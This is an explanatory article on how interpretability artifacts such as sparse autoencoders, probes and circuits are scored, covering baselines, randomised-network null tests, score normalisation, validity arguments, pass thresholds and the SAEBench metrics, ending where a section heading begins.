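# Benchmarks for interpretability artifacts: pass thresholds, baselines and what a passing score establishes

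## Artifacts, scores and baselines

Interpretability research tries to find out what happens inside a neural network, while ordinary testing only records the network's outputs. Engineers design the process that trains a language model, but they don't choose what it learns, and the result is billions of unlabeled numerical weights. Interpretability methods produce artifacts, which represent some part of the model in a form a person can inspect, such as a dictionary of recurring patterns, a classifier, a wiring diagram or a sentence in English.

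Researchers score artifacts on benchmarks and often set a pass threshold, a cutoff above which an artifact counts as good, interpretable or faithful. What a pass establishes depends largely on what else would have passed. A score of 0.90 may reflect real insight into the network, but a random artifact might have scored nearly as high, and so might a classifier that counts words and never uses the network. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) list missing baselines among the main evaluation problems. They say that many papers report interpretability gains without adequately comparing them against random activations, single neurons or purely behavioural methods.

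### What the methods produce

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a list of numbers, called its activations. Each layer of the network adds its output to this list, and later layers take their input from the running total, called the residual stream. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google used in many of these experiments, the list has 2,304 numbers and the network has 26 layers.

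The individual numbers are hard to interpret, because one position in the list tends to respond to several unrelated things. A common hypothesis is that the network stores more features than it has positions, and that each feature is a direction in the space of activations. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) rests on this hypothesis. It is a small network with two halves. An encoder turns the activation $x$ into a much longer list $z$ that consists mostly of zeros, and a decoder rebuilds an approximation $\hat{x}$ from that list:

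$$z = f(W^{\text{enc}}x + b^{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W^{\text{dec}}z + b^{\text{dec}}$$

Here $f$ is a function such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Each entry of $z$ is a latent. A latent's activation pattern is the set of tokens on which it is above zero, and its direction is the column of $W^{\text{dec}}$ that it adds to the reconstruction. For example, one latent might activate on tokens that begin with the letter S.

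The number of latents active on a given token is the L0. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a shared suite of SAE tests, give 20 to 200 as the typical range. That is a tiny fraction of the dictionary: the SAEs that Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained on Gemma-2-2B had 73,728 latents each, 32 for every number in the activation. The standard training loss has two terms:

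$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1\right]$$

The reconstruction loss, on the left, is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The term on the right adds up the sizes of the latents' activations, which pushes most of them to zero, and a larger $\lambda$ pushes harder. This term is used in place of L0 because L0 is a count of active latents and has no slope for gradient descent to follow. Several newer designs drop this penalty and fix the number of active latents directly.

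The loss has no term for what a latent means, so a person or, more often now, another language model has to read the texts on which the latent fires and describe what they have in common (e.g. "math expressions"). This explanation is a separate artifact. Its automated interpretability score measures how well a language model, given the explanation, predicts where the latent fires.

A probe tests for a property that the researcher has already chosen. For example, a researcher might run a few thousand film reviews labeled "positive" or "negative" through the model, record the activations at one layer, and fit a simple classifier, typically logistic regression, to predict the labels from those activations. High accuracy on new reviews means that a simple rule can extract information about sentiment from the activations, but not that the model uses that information. Barez and colleagues point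 out that activations can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses, and that a probe can succeed by detecting a correlate of the property, as when it predicts part of speech from word frequency.

Unlike SAEs and probes, which concern what the activations contain, circuits concern computation. A circuit is a subset of the model's components and connections that researchers hypothesize carries out a given task. A standard example is completing a repeated sequence. Given the tokens A B C A B, a model should predict C. In a small two-layer model, two attention heads (components that move information between token positions) are enough to do this. A head in the earlier layer copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of C holds information about the first B. At the second B, a head in the later layer attends to the position holding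 that information and raises the probability of C.

Researchers check such a story by interfering with the network. Ablation replaces the activations of a component with zeros or with their average value, which removes whatever that component contributed on this particular input. Patching replaces them with activations from a different run. In both cases the measured effect of a set of components $S$ on an input $x$ is

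$$s_S(x) = M\big(f(x)\big) - M\big(f(x_{[S\leftarrow \tilde{h}]})\big)$$

where $f$ is the model, $\tilde{h}$ the replacement activations and $M$ a measure of performance, such as the model's preference for the right answer over a wrong one. Patching works on latents too. An experimenter can transfer selected latent values from the token "Tokyo" to the token "Paris" and check whether the model now places Paris in Japan while still completing "People in Paris speak" with "French". If it does, those latents carry the country separately from the language. For a circuit the usual score is faithfulness: the experimenter ablates everything outside the circuit and measures how closely the remainder reproduces the full model's behaviour.

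### Proxy metrics

Nobody has a list of the features a language model really uses. Researchers can test an image classifier against photographs that people have labelled, but they have no comparable labels for the 73,728 latents of an SAE. Karvonen and colleagues say this is why researchers rely on proxy metrics, which are measurable scores that stand in for a property they cannot measure directly. Barez and colleagues also leave open whether explanations of a network's mechanisms have an objective ground truth at all.

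The most common proxy for SAE quality is explained variance:

$$\text{Explained variance} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert x-\mathbb{E}[x]\rVert_2^2\right]}$$

The denominator is the squared error of an SAE that always returns the average activation. That SAE scores 0, and one that reconstructs every activation perfectly scores 1. A score of 0.71 means that the SAE's squared error is 29% of the denominator.

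Accurate reconstruction does not guarantee a useful analysis. Karvonen and colleagues describe an extreme case, an SAE with unlimited latents and an L0 of 1. It could in theory reconstruct every possible activation perfectly by giving each one its own latent, without revealing anything about the model.

Korznikov and colleagues found a less contrived version of the problem using artificial activations whose true features they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation as a sum of about 20 of them, with some directions appearing far more often than others. Then they trained SAEs of four designs with the correct number of latents and the correct L0. All four reached an explained variance of about 0.71. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, nearly all of them the most frequent ones, and the best design recovered 43%. The experiment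 is simplified, because the artificial features switch on independently of one another and features in a real network are correlated. It still shows that good reconstruction doesn't imply correct features, even under conditions that favour the SAEs.

Artificial data also provide the only way to check a proxy against what it stands for. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) does this by training SAEs on synthetic activations and testing whether their benchmark scores rise and fall with their true quality. This check is impossible on a real model, so a proxy score there has to be interpreted by comparison.

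### Chance, null, competitor, oracle

Four reference points help to interpret a score. The lowest is chance, which people tend to assume is 50% for a yes-or-no question. When one answer is more common, a rule that always gives that answer can score much higher. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) therefore uses the share of the larger class, $\max(P(y{=}1), P(y{=}0))$, as the floor for its probes.

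An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose a probe is meant to flag harmful prompts. The test set has 1,000 prompts, 900 harmless and 100 harmful, and the probe labels 900 of them correctly. Its accuracy is 90%, and so is the accuracy of a rule that answers "harmless" every time. Accuracy is an average of the success rates on the two kinds of prompt, weighted by how common each kind is, so very different probes can arrive at the same figure. Moving the probe, unchanged, to a test set with 500 prompts of each kind separates them:

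| Probe | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts cleared | Accuracy, 900/100 set | Accuracy, 500/500 set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "harmless" | 0% | 100% | 90% | 50% |
| Misses half of the harmful prompts | 50% | 94.4% | 90% | 72% |
| Equally good on both kinds | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Balancing the data corrects only the baseline for guessing. A probe that scores 90% on the balanced set clearly beats guessing, but its accuracy may not depend on anything the model learned in training.

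A null baseline is the score of an artifact from which the structure of interest has been removed. A researcher might randomise the network's weights, hold an SAE's directions near random values, or shuffle the labels before fitting a probe, then run the rest of the analysis unchanged. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a brain-imaging study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a scanner and found "significant" brain responses using the standard analysis of the day. The paper describes a similar test on BERT, an older language model, in which a simple probe classified the sentiment of film reviews with non-trivial accuracy even though the model's weights were entirely random. Random weights scramble the input without erasing it, so the activations still depend on which words the review contained. According to the paper, the troublesome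 cases are effects that look large compared with chance but small compared with a randomised network.

What a null baseline measures depends on what the researcher randomizes. Shuffling the labels shows how high a probe can score by fitting noise, while randomizing the model's weights shows how much of the score comes from the input and the architecture without any training. An artifact can easily beat the shuffled-label baseline and still fail to beat the random-weight baseline.

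The competitor baseline is the score of a simpler method that works. For probes on text, that method is usually a classifier on word counts. To recognise unsafe prompts, *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) turns each prompt into a list with one number per vocabulary word. Each number records how often the word occurs, with less weight for words that appear in most prompts. The paper fits one logistic regression to these lists and another to the activations, so the two classifiers differ only in their input. Any advantage the probe has must then come from something the word counts lack.

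On some tasks, a probe has little room to beat a baseline that uses only the words in the text. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports that word patterns alone reach an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.98 on detecting toxic text and jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safety training. (AUROC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one; guessing gives 0.5.) A classifier can rely on slurs and stock attack phrases in such data, so a probe with an AUROC of 0.95 is weak evidence about the model's internals. By contrast, *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) found that its attention-based probe did significantly better than the word-statistics classifier it used as a lower bound.

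The top of the scale is set by an oracle, an artifact that has the true answer by construction. For an SAE on artificial data, this would be a dictionary filled in with the true directions. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark of artificial activations with 16,384 known features, includes something close to an oracle in its probes, which were trained on the true record of when each feature fires. On the 4,096 most frequent features, these probes reached a mean F1 of 0.974 (F1 combines the share of firings found with the share of detections that were correct), while the best SAE design peaked at about 0.88. The SAEs had therefore missed some information that was present in the activations. An oracle also tests the benchmark, because if a dictionary known to be correct gets a mediocre score, the metric is at fault.

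"Accuracy 0.90" is an absolute result, and "0.90 against 0.88 for word counts" is a comparative one. The comparative form is much harder to misread. *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* (2026) turns it into a ratio, the share of a complex method's gain over a trivial predictor that a simple baseline recovers:

$$\text{baseline strength} = \frac{M_{\text{baseline}} - M_{\text{trivial}}}{M_{\text{method}} - M_{\text{trivial}}}$$

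With the trivial predictor at 0.50, word counts at 0.88 achieve 95% of the improvement that a probe at 0.90 does. The same arithmetic applies to a null baseline. Korznikov and colleagues report an automated interpretability score of 0.90 for trained SAEs and 0.87 for SAEs whose directions were kept close to their random starting values, on a test where guessing gives 0.50. The constrained SAEs therefore achieve more than nine-tenths of the trained SAEs' improvement over guessing.

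A result can look stronger against one baseline than another, even within one experiment. In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), a probe for ten emotions scored 63.6%, compared with 10.6% with shuffled labels and 54.6% for word counts. Some researchers now include the baseline comparison in the pass threshold. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* counts a probe as evidence of information inside the model only if it beats both the majority class and a classifier on the question text. The figure to report is the probe's margin, in percentage points, over the stronger of these two baselines.

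## Theory: how much a passing score can support

Drawing a conclusion about a network from a benchmark takes three steps. The researcher first scales a raw measurement, usually to a number between 0 and 1. The researcher then considers how easily a bad artifact could have scored as high, which determines whether a high score counts as evidence. Finally, the researcher checks whether that evidence supports the intended claim, which often goes well beyond what the benchmark measured.

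### Scaling

Most scores in this field are normalised, meaning that they give a result's position between a floor and a ceiling:

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

For explained variance, the floor is the average activation. Loss recovered, another common measure of reconstruction, has a different floor. It measures how well the language model predicts text when an SAE's reconstructions replace the model's activations at one layer. *Beyond Redundancy* (2025), a paper on SAE design, describes calculating it by running the model on the same text three times, first with the original activations, then with the reconstructions, and then with zeros in their place. Each run gives a cross-entropy loss, which is high when the model assigns a low probability to the actual next token.

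$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) points out that under this definition, an SAE that outputs only zeros scores 0% and a perfect one scores 100%.

Zeros make a very low floor. Setting the residual stream to zero wipes out everything the earlier layers computed, so the model's predictions collapse and $L_{\text{zero}}$ is huge. Suppose a model has an original loss of 2.0, a loss of 12 under zero ablation, and a loss of 5 under mean ablation. These numbers are invented, but they show what the floor does to the score:

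| Loss with the SAE | Loss the SAE adds | Score, zero-ablation floor | Score, mean-ablation floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 0.2 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| 2.6 | 0.6 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.67 |

With a pass threshold of 0.90, all three SAEs pass against the zero-ablation floor and only the first passes against the other.

Changing the floor never changes the ranking of SAEs trained on the same layer of the same model. Comparisons between layers are less reliable, because each layer has its own zero-ablation loss. Suppose one SAE raises the loss from 2.0 to 2.3 at a layer where zero ablation gives 12, and another raises it from 2.0 to 2.1 at a layer where zero ablation gives 4. The first scores 0.97 and the second 0.95, although the first raises the loss three times as much.

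Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI warned in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) that even a very poor explanation of a model's behaviour can score well against zero ablation, and they proposed a different scale. They replaced the model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions, measured the loss, and worked out how much training compute a language model would need to reach the same loss. Their largest SAE, which had 16 million latents and reconstructed activations from GPT-4, scored 98.2% against zero ablation but 10% on the compute scale, meaning that GPT-4 with the SAE in place predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute.

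The compute figure is easier to interpret, but calculating it requires a curve relating loss to compute for comparable models, which outside researchers may not have. Loss also falls slowly as compute grows, so a small rise in loss converts to a large cut in compute, which can make 10% sound alarming even though 98.2% sounds reassuring. Karvonen and colleagues and *Beyond Redundancy* still use the zero-ablation floor to define loss recovered. Readers can correct for the floor if a paper prints the raw losses next to the score.

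### Evidence

A pass supports a claim only to the extent that artifacts for which the claim is false tend to fail. Bayes' rule makes this exact:

$$\frac{P(\text{true}\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{false}\mid\text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})} \times \frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{true})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{false})}$$

The last factor is the likelihood ratio, which is the pass rate when a claim is true divided by the pass rate when it is false. A claim such as "this latent responds to legal language" might start at a probability of 50%, and a benchmark might pass 95% of the latents for which such a claim is true. If the benchmark also passes 85% of the latents for which it is false, the ratio is 1.12 and a pass raises the probability to 53%. If it passes only 5% of them, the ratio is 19 and a pass raises the probability to 95%. A developer who tested only latents with true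 claims couldn't tell the two benchmarks apart, because both pass 95% of them.

A null baseline can be used to estimate the denominator of the likelihood ratio. Korznikov and colleagues' constrained SAEs, whose directions are nearly random, averaged 0.87 on automated interpretability, while ordinary SAEs averaged 0.90. If individual SAEs score close to those averages, nearly all of both kinds pass a threshold of 0.80, so the likelihood ratio is near 1.

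Adding more easy tests helps little. If good artifacts pass each test 95% of the time and bad ones 85%, five passes raise the probability that an artifact is good from 50% to only 64%, assuming the tests err independently. If the same bad artifacts pass all five tests, the last four passes add nothing.

Failing an easy test is more informative than passing one. Only 5% of good latents fail it, compared with 15% of bad ones, so a failure lowers the probability that a latent is good from 50% to 25%. This makes easy tests useful for screening. Karvonen and colleagues similarly call the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction "necessary but not sufficient" for evaluating SAEs.

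The probability that a passing candidate is right also depends on how likely it was to be right before the test. A researcher who searches thousands of latents for one that tracks deception should expect most candidates to be wrong. If one candidate in ten is right, a pass on the strict test, which passes 95% of right candidates and 5% of wrong ones, raises the probability to 68%. From even odds, a pass raises it to 95%.

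Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, reaches a related conclusion without using starting odds. She calls a test of a claim severe if it would very probably have shown the claim to be false if it were false. Passing a severe test supports the claim, but passing a test gives no support if the claim would have passed even if it were false.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a test with no severity. A model translating "the doctor" into Spanish has to choose a gender, and a researcher finds a neuron that makes it choose the masculine "el". The neuron might respond to doctors, which would suggest bias, or to men. In the example's imagined training data, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. Both explanations predict the same activations on such data, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1 no matter how many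 sentences the researcher tests. Sentences about female doctors or male nurses would separate the two explanations.

### The randomised-network test

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the null baseline into a formal hypothesis test. The researcher chooses a statistic $T$ that measures how well an explanation fits, such as a probe's test accuracy, and computes $T_{\text{obs}}$ on the real network. Then the researcher builds $B$ null networks, which keep the architecture but lack the mechanism in question, and runs the entire method again on each. For a probe, this means fitting a new probe to every null network. The p-value is

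$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \geq T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}$$

where $T_b$ is the statistic on null network $b$. If 3 of 100 null networks match or beat the real one, $\hat{p}$ is 4/101, or 0.04. Adding 1 to the top and bottom keeps the false alarm rate at or below the chosen level for any number of null networks. The number does limit how small the p-value can get: with 20 null networks the minimum is 1/21, just under 0.05.

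A significance level of 5% caps the denominator of the likelihood ratio at 5%, provided "false" means that the result came from the null family, so the choice of family matters a great deal. Randomising all the weights tests whether training contributed anything. To test what the later layers contributed, a researcher can keep the trained token embeddings (the lists of numbers the model looks up for each token before its first layer) and randomise everything after them. A partially trained checkpoint tests whether the structure appeared late in training. The paper also lists random rotations of the activations, which suit claims about individual neurons. They are useless for testing an ordinary linear probe, because rotation preserves all the linear information and the probe's weights can rotate to match. Several of these nulls need at most one forward pass, so the test is feasible on large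 models.

The paper tries the test on three probing tasks, with 100 null networks each:

- **Sentiment of film reviews, in BERT.** Probes on every layer beat random guessing by a wide margin. None did significantly better than probes on fully randomised copies of BERT, although the later layers trended upwards.
- **Parts of speech, in BERT.** Only the middle layers beat the randomised networks. The other layers still contain the information, because much of it is already in the token embeddings and survives random layers.
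- **Locations of places, in Pythia-160m, a small open model.** The probes predicted latitude and longitude from place names. The embeddings alone gave an $R^2$ (the share of variance predicted) of about 0.45, which fell to about 0.38 after a pass through randomised layers. The trained layers did slightly better than the randomised ones, and by the end of the network they were about 25 standard deviations ahead.

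The last result shows why a p-value should be reported with an effect size. The randomised networks' scores varied so little that a modest improvement over them amounted to a lead of 25 standard deviations. Most of what the probe found was already in the embeddings.

The sentiment result doesn't show that BERT learned nothing about sentiment, because the test limits the rate of false alarms but not the rate of missed differences. With 1,000 sentences per probe, the test could easily miss a small advantage.

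Rejecting the null leaves a lot open as well. Nobody seriously believes that a trained network has random weights, and a network that had learned only which words tend to occur together would beat the null too. A rejection also doesn't single out one explanation. The paper illustrates this with a tiny network that takes one bit, $X$. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy it, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. Researchers might propose three circuits: A alone, B alone, or both. To evaluate a circuit, they set every node outside it to zero:

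| Input and intervention | Full network | Circuit A | Circuit B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X=1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $X=0$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $X=0$, force A to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $X=0$, force B to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Ordinary faithfulness tests use only the first two rows, where all three circuits score perfectly. Preferring the smallest circuit leaves a tie between A and B, which more measurements of the same kind cannot break. Forcing the nodes to values they would not normally take breaks the tie, and only the circuit with both nodes passes. When such interventions are unavailable, the paper recommends reporting every explanation that fits equally well. Statistical tests designed for circuits have the same problem.

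### Validity

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) borrows a framework for getting from evidence to a claim from psychological testing, where researchers have long argued over what an intelligence test measures. In this argument-based account, validity belongs to an interpretation of a score, so the same benchmark can be valid for one inference and invalid for another. Calling a benchmark "valid" is therefore incomplete without naming the inference. The paper writes the inference as $M \wedge A \rightarrow I$, meaning that a measurement $M$ and some assumptions $A$ together imply a conclusion $I$. The researcher states the conclusion, lists the assumptions it needs, gathers evidence for and against each, and then narrows the conclusion to what the evidence supports.

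Suppose a probe has an AUROC of 0.95 on a test set of jailbreaks. To conclude that it will do as well on new prompts from the same source, a researcher needs a large enough test set, drawn from that source and kept out of training. Extending the conclusion to other collections of jailbreaks requires evidence that performance holds up across datasets. Saying that the probe detects jailbreaks in general also assumes that the examples cover what people mean by the word. Using it to block prompts requires weighing the harm of missed jailbreaks against the harm of wrongly blocked prompts. Interpretability researchers usually care about a different claim, that the model represents "jailbreak" internally and acts on it. Freiesleben and Zezulka developed their conditions for predictive benchmarks, and a claim about mechanism needs further assumptions and different evidence.

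Freiesleben and Zezulka illustrate narrowing with their main case study, ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs on which researchers compared image classifiers for years. When another group rebuilt the dataset by the original procedure, the classifiers did about 11% to 14% worse, but their ranking stayed the same. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet supports claims about which classifier is better, but that its absolute error rates are a poor guide to performance elsewhere. The ImageNet result is no reason to assume that rankings of interpretability artifacts are as stable.

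A benchmark's name is weak evidence of what it measures. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 language models on 56 benchmarks and checked whether benchmarks for the same concept rank the models alike. The models' ranking by accuracy on BBQ, a test for social bias, was closer to their rankings on the reasoning benchmarks than to those on the other bias benchmarks. Benchmarks with the same format sometimes agreed more closely than benchmarks for the same concept. If this carries over to interpretability, two explanation scores could agree because they use the same language model as judge.

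Low scores need a validity argument too. Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss a contest to predict how teenagers' lives had turned out, which received 160 models. On a scale where predicting the average scores 0, the best model for school grades scored 0.19. That could mean that grades are unpredictable, or that the survey was too small or omitted something important. A failed probe is ambiguous in the same way. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, describe a toy network that stores two features in a single dimension. As the features become rarer, a simple nonlinear decoder recovers both almost perfectly, while every linear decoder misses at least half the variance of each. A linear probe can therefore do poorly on this network even though the network stores both features.

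### From scores to mechanisms

Several groups have proposed rules for inferring mechanisms from such evidence. Shi and colleagues grade claims about a feature on six levels, from its presence in the activations up to an explanation of the network's computation. A successful probe supports a claim near the bottom, while a claim near the top requires intervening on the feature and measuring a change in behaviour. Lee and colleagues want interpretability claims to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) draw on neuroscience and want researchers to establish whether they are studying the right kind of object (such as a neuron or a population of neurons), whether the network uses the information, what role each component plays, how the roles fit together, and what stays the same across conditions.

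All of them would reject the inference from "a probe can read this" to "the network uses this". They differ on harder cases, and the two examples from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* are good tests.

The film review probe shows a problem with using reproducibility as a standard. Anyone who reruns the experiment should get about the same accuracy, because a method that finds structure in random networks will find it every time. A replication would therefore miss the flaw that the randomised-network test catches. Hu and colleagues warn that results depend on how researchers measure, but their principles do not require a randomised network as a control.

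The two-node network is a problem for the rule that researchers should intervene and look for a change. Setting A to zero changes nothing, because B still carries the bit, and setting B to zero changes nothing either. A researcher who ablated one node at a time would conclude that the network uses neither. Hu and colleagues anticipate this problem, citing evidence that later components partly compensate when researchers ablate attention heads. They also cite a parallel in zebra finches, which stop singing when scientists suddenly silence one brain region but recover after its permanent removal. They recommend designing interventions for which rival accounts predict different results, as in the last two rows of the table. On this point, their rule is better than a general demand for causal evidence.

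The deepest disagreement is over when to decide what the object of study is. Suppose a researcher trains two SAEs from different random starting points on the same activations. Hu and colleagues cite work in which the individual latents differ between such runs but the subspaces they occupy remain similar. Under Lee and colleagues' standard, a claim about one of those latents fails. Hu and colleagues would make the claim about the subspace instead. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* would have the researcher declare in advance which explanations are admissible and what counts as a good fit, then report the whole set of latents that fit equally well.

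Moving up a level is reasonable, but each new level is another chance to find a pattern by luck. The original salmon study had a similar problem because it tested many locations in the brain without correcting for the number of tests. A researcher can get the benefits of both approaches by exploring levels freely and then testing the final choice against a null, on new training runs and new data. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from its requirements, so its rules allow this order.

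### What a cutoff discards

A pass threshold discards part of the evidence in a score. With a cutoff of 0.80, scores of 0.81 and 0.99 both pass and 0.79 fails, even though 0.79 and 0.81 are nearly the same result.

The loss can change rankings. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EverydayBench*, tested AI agents on 77 everyday digital tasks, such as planning trips and comparing products. The subject is far from interpretability, but they published an unusually clear check of their own cutoff. An agent passes a task if its overall score is at least 85% and no part of the work scores below 3 out of 5. Of the 19 systems in the main ranking, GPT-6 Sol running in a program called Qwen Code came 17th by mean score and 8th by pass rate. GPT-6 Luna in another program, Codex, came 8th by mean score and 10th by pass rate. Their pass rates cross as the cutoff rises:

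| Cutoff on the overall score | GPT-6 Sol in Qwen Code | GPT-6 Luna in Codex |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 52.0% | 62.3% |
| 80% | 44.2% | 46.8% |
| 85% | 32.5% | 29.9% |
| 90% | 20.8% | 14.3% |
| 95% | 10.4% | 5.2% |

The first system has more excellent results but a lower average, so it must also have more bad ones. Which system is better depends on whether the user needs finished work or can use partial work, and no cutoff can determine that.

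The overall ranking of the 19 systems was more stable. At cutoffs between 75% and 90%, its rank correlation with the ranking at 85% was at least 0.94, where 1 means an identical order. At 95%, the correlation fell to 0.87. The share of runs that passed was far more sensitive to the cutoff, dropping from 54% at the lowest cutoff to 32% at 85% and 7% at the highest. A claim like "the agents complete a third of the tasks" therefore depends largely on the cutoff.

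The same thing can happen when researchers report the percentage of an SAE's latents that are "interpretable". Suppose half the latents in one SAE have an automated interpretability score of 0.95 and the other half score 0.50, which is chance, while every latent in a second SAE scores 0.75. With a cutoff of 0.80, the first SAE is 50% interpretable and the second is 0%. With a cutoff of 0.70, the first is still 50% interpretable, but the second is 100%. The mean scores, 0.725 and 0.75, are close, so only the full distribution of scores shows how different the two SAEs are.

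## A shared benchmark suite and its audit: SAEBench

SAEBench has no pass threshold. Karvonen and colleagues released a trial version in December 2024 and a full one in March 2025, and it has become the de facto standard for comparing SAEs. Researchers who propose a new design run the suite and cite the metrics on which their design beats existing ones. This argument holds only if the gap is larger than chance would produce and higher scores go with better SAEs. David Chanin, who co-wrote SAEBench, tested both conditions in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (May 2026). He advises researchers to stop using two of the eight metrics, and he found the others he tested noisier than the field assumed.

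### The eight metrics

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs for the suite. They used seven designs, three dictionary sizes (about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents) and six target values of L0 between 20 and 640. They trained each SAE on activations from a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B or Pythia-160M, a much smaller model. They used the same 500 million tokens in the same order for every SAE, so differences in score cannot be due to the training data.

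| Group | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | Loss recovered | How well the model predicts text with the SAE's reconstructions in place |
| Interpretability | Automated interpretability | How well a language model predicts a latent's firing from an explanation |
| Concept detection | Sparse probing | How well one or a few latents identify a labelled concept |
| Concept detection | Feature absorption | How much of a concept has leaked out of its main latents |
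| Disentanglement | RAVEL | Whether swapping latents changes one fact and spares related ones |
| Disentanglement | Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether deleting latents removes a bias from a classifier |
| Disentanglement | Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether deleting latents harms one classifier and spares others |
| Disentanglement | Unlearning | Whether suppressing latents removes knowledge of one subject |

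Automated interpretability covers 1,000 latents per SAE. For each one, GPT-4o mini writes an explanation from texts on which the latent fires. A judge then receives the explanation and 14 shuffled text sequences: two on which the latent fires most strongly, two sampled from its other firings, and ten random ones. The score is the share of the 14 that the judge classifies correctly. If the latent doesn't fire on any of the ten random sequences, a judge that always answers "does not fire" gets 10 of 14 right, or 0.71. Chanin measured a score of 0.84, less than halfway from 0.71 to a perfect score, for an SAE from Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models.

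The unlearning test forces selected latents to negative values wherever they fire, which is meant to erase a model's knowledge of dangerous biology. It uses only questions that the model originally answered correctly. The suite runs 16 combinations of settings, discards those that reduce accuracy on unrelated exam questions below 99%, and reports the lowest biology accuracy among the rest. The 99% rule is the closest SAEBench comes to a pass threshold, but it limits the loss of unrelated knowledge and doesn't set a standard for the SAE.

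### Detecting a concept

Sparse probing tests whether a single latent, or a handful, can identify a concept that people have labelled. The suite has 35 yes-or-no tasks from five datasets, on matters such as a person's profession, the language of a document or the topic of a news story. Each task has 4,000 training texts and 1,000 test texts, and the procedure has three steps:

1. Run the texts through the model and the SAE, and average each latent's activation over the tokens of each text.
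2. Compare each latent's average on positive and negative texts, and keep the $k$ latents with the largest differences.
3. Fit a logistic regression to those $k$ latents and measure its accuracy on the test texts.

The main results use $k=1$, where the classifier is a cutoff on one latent. A high score means that some latent tracks the concept, but it gives no evidence about the thousands of latents that aren't selected for any of the 35 tasks. One baseline, a classifier that uses a single dimension of the residual stream, scored 0.65 on Gemma-2-2B, and all the SAEs tested beat it significantly. This baseline is weak because individual dimensions respond to several unrelated things. The SAEs' scores also fell within a narrow range.

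Training for sparsity encourages a fault called feature absorption. Suppose one latent fires on tokens that begin with S and another fires on the word "short". Because "short" begins with S, the SAE can activate one latent instead of two by having the "short" latent add the S direction as well. The S latent then fires on most S words but misses an arbitrary few, so the explanation "begins with S" is slightly wrong in a way that is hard to notice.

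Karvonen and colleagues measure absorption on first letters, where the right answer is never in doubt. They train a logistic regression for each letter on the model's activations and treat its direction $p$ as the true direction of the feature. Sparse probing then finds the letter's main latents, which are the best single latent plus any further one that raises F1 by more than 0.03. On each test token that the logistic regression gets right, they check whether the main latents supply all of the activation's component along $p$. If not, they compute how much of the SAE's version of the feature comes from other latents:

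$$\text{absorption} = \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{other}} a_i\, d_i \cdot p}{\sum_{i \in \text{other}} a_i\, d_i \cdot p + \sum_{i \in \text{main}} a_i\, d_i \cdot p}$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation of latent $i$ and $d_i$ is its direction. If the main latents contribute 2 units and the others 6, absorption is 0.75. The suite averages this over tokens and reports 1 minus the result, so a higher score is better.

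Two cutoffs determine which "other" latents count. In December 2024 a latent needed a cosine similarity of at least 0.025 with $p$ and had to supply at least 40% of the component along $p$. The 2025 paper effectively removes these cutoffs by setting them to −1 and 0, because inspection had shown that several latents often share the absorbed part. Any latent that contributes positively along $p$ now counts, so absorption scores from the two versions are not comparable.

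The absorption results also changed when Karvonen and colleagues improved the training of one baseline, SAEs of the original ReLU design. In the first release, these SAEs seemed to have less absorption than newer designs, but after the improvement they had the most. The authors concluded that the early ReLU SAEs had looked good because a large share of their latents never fired.

### Changing one thing and sparing the rest

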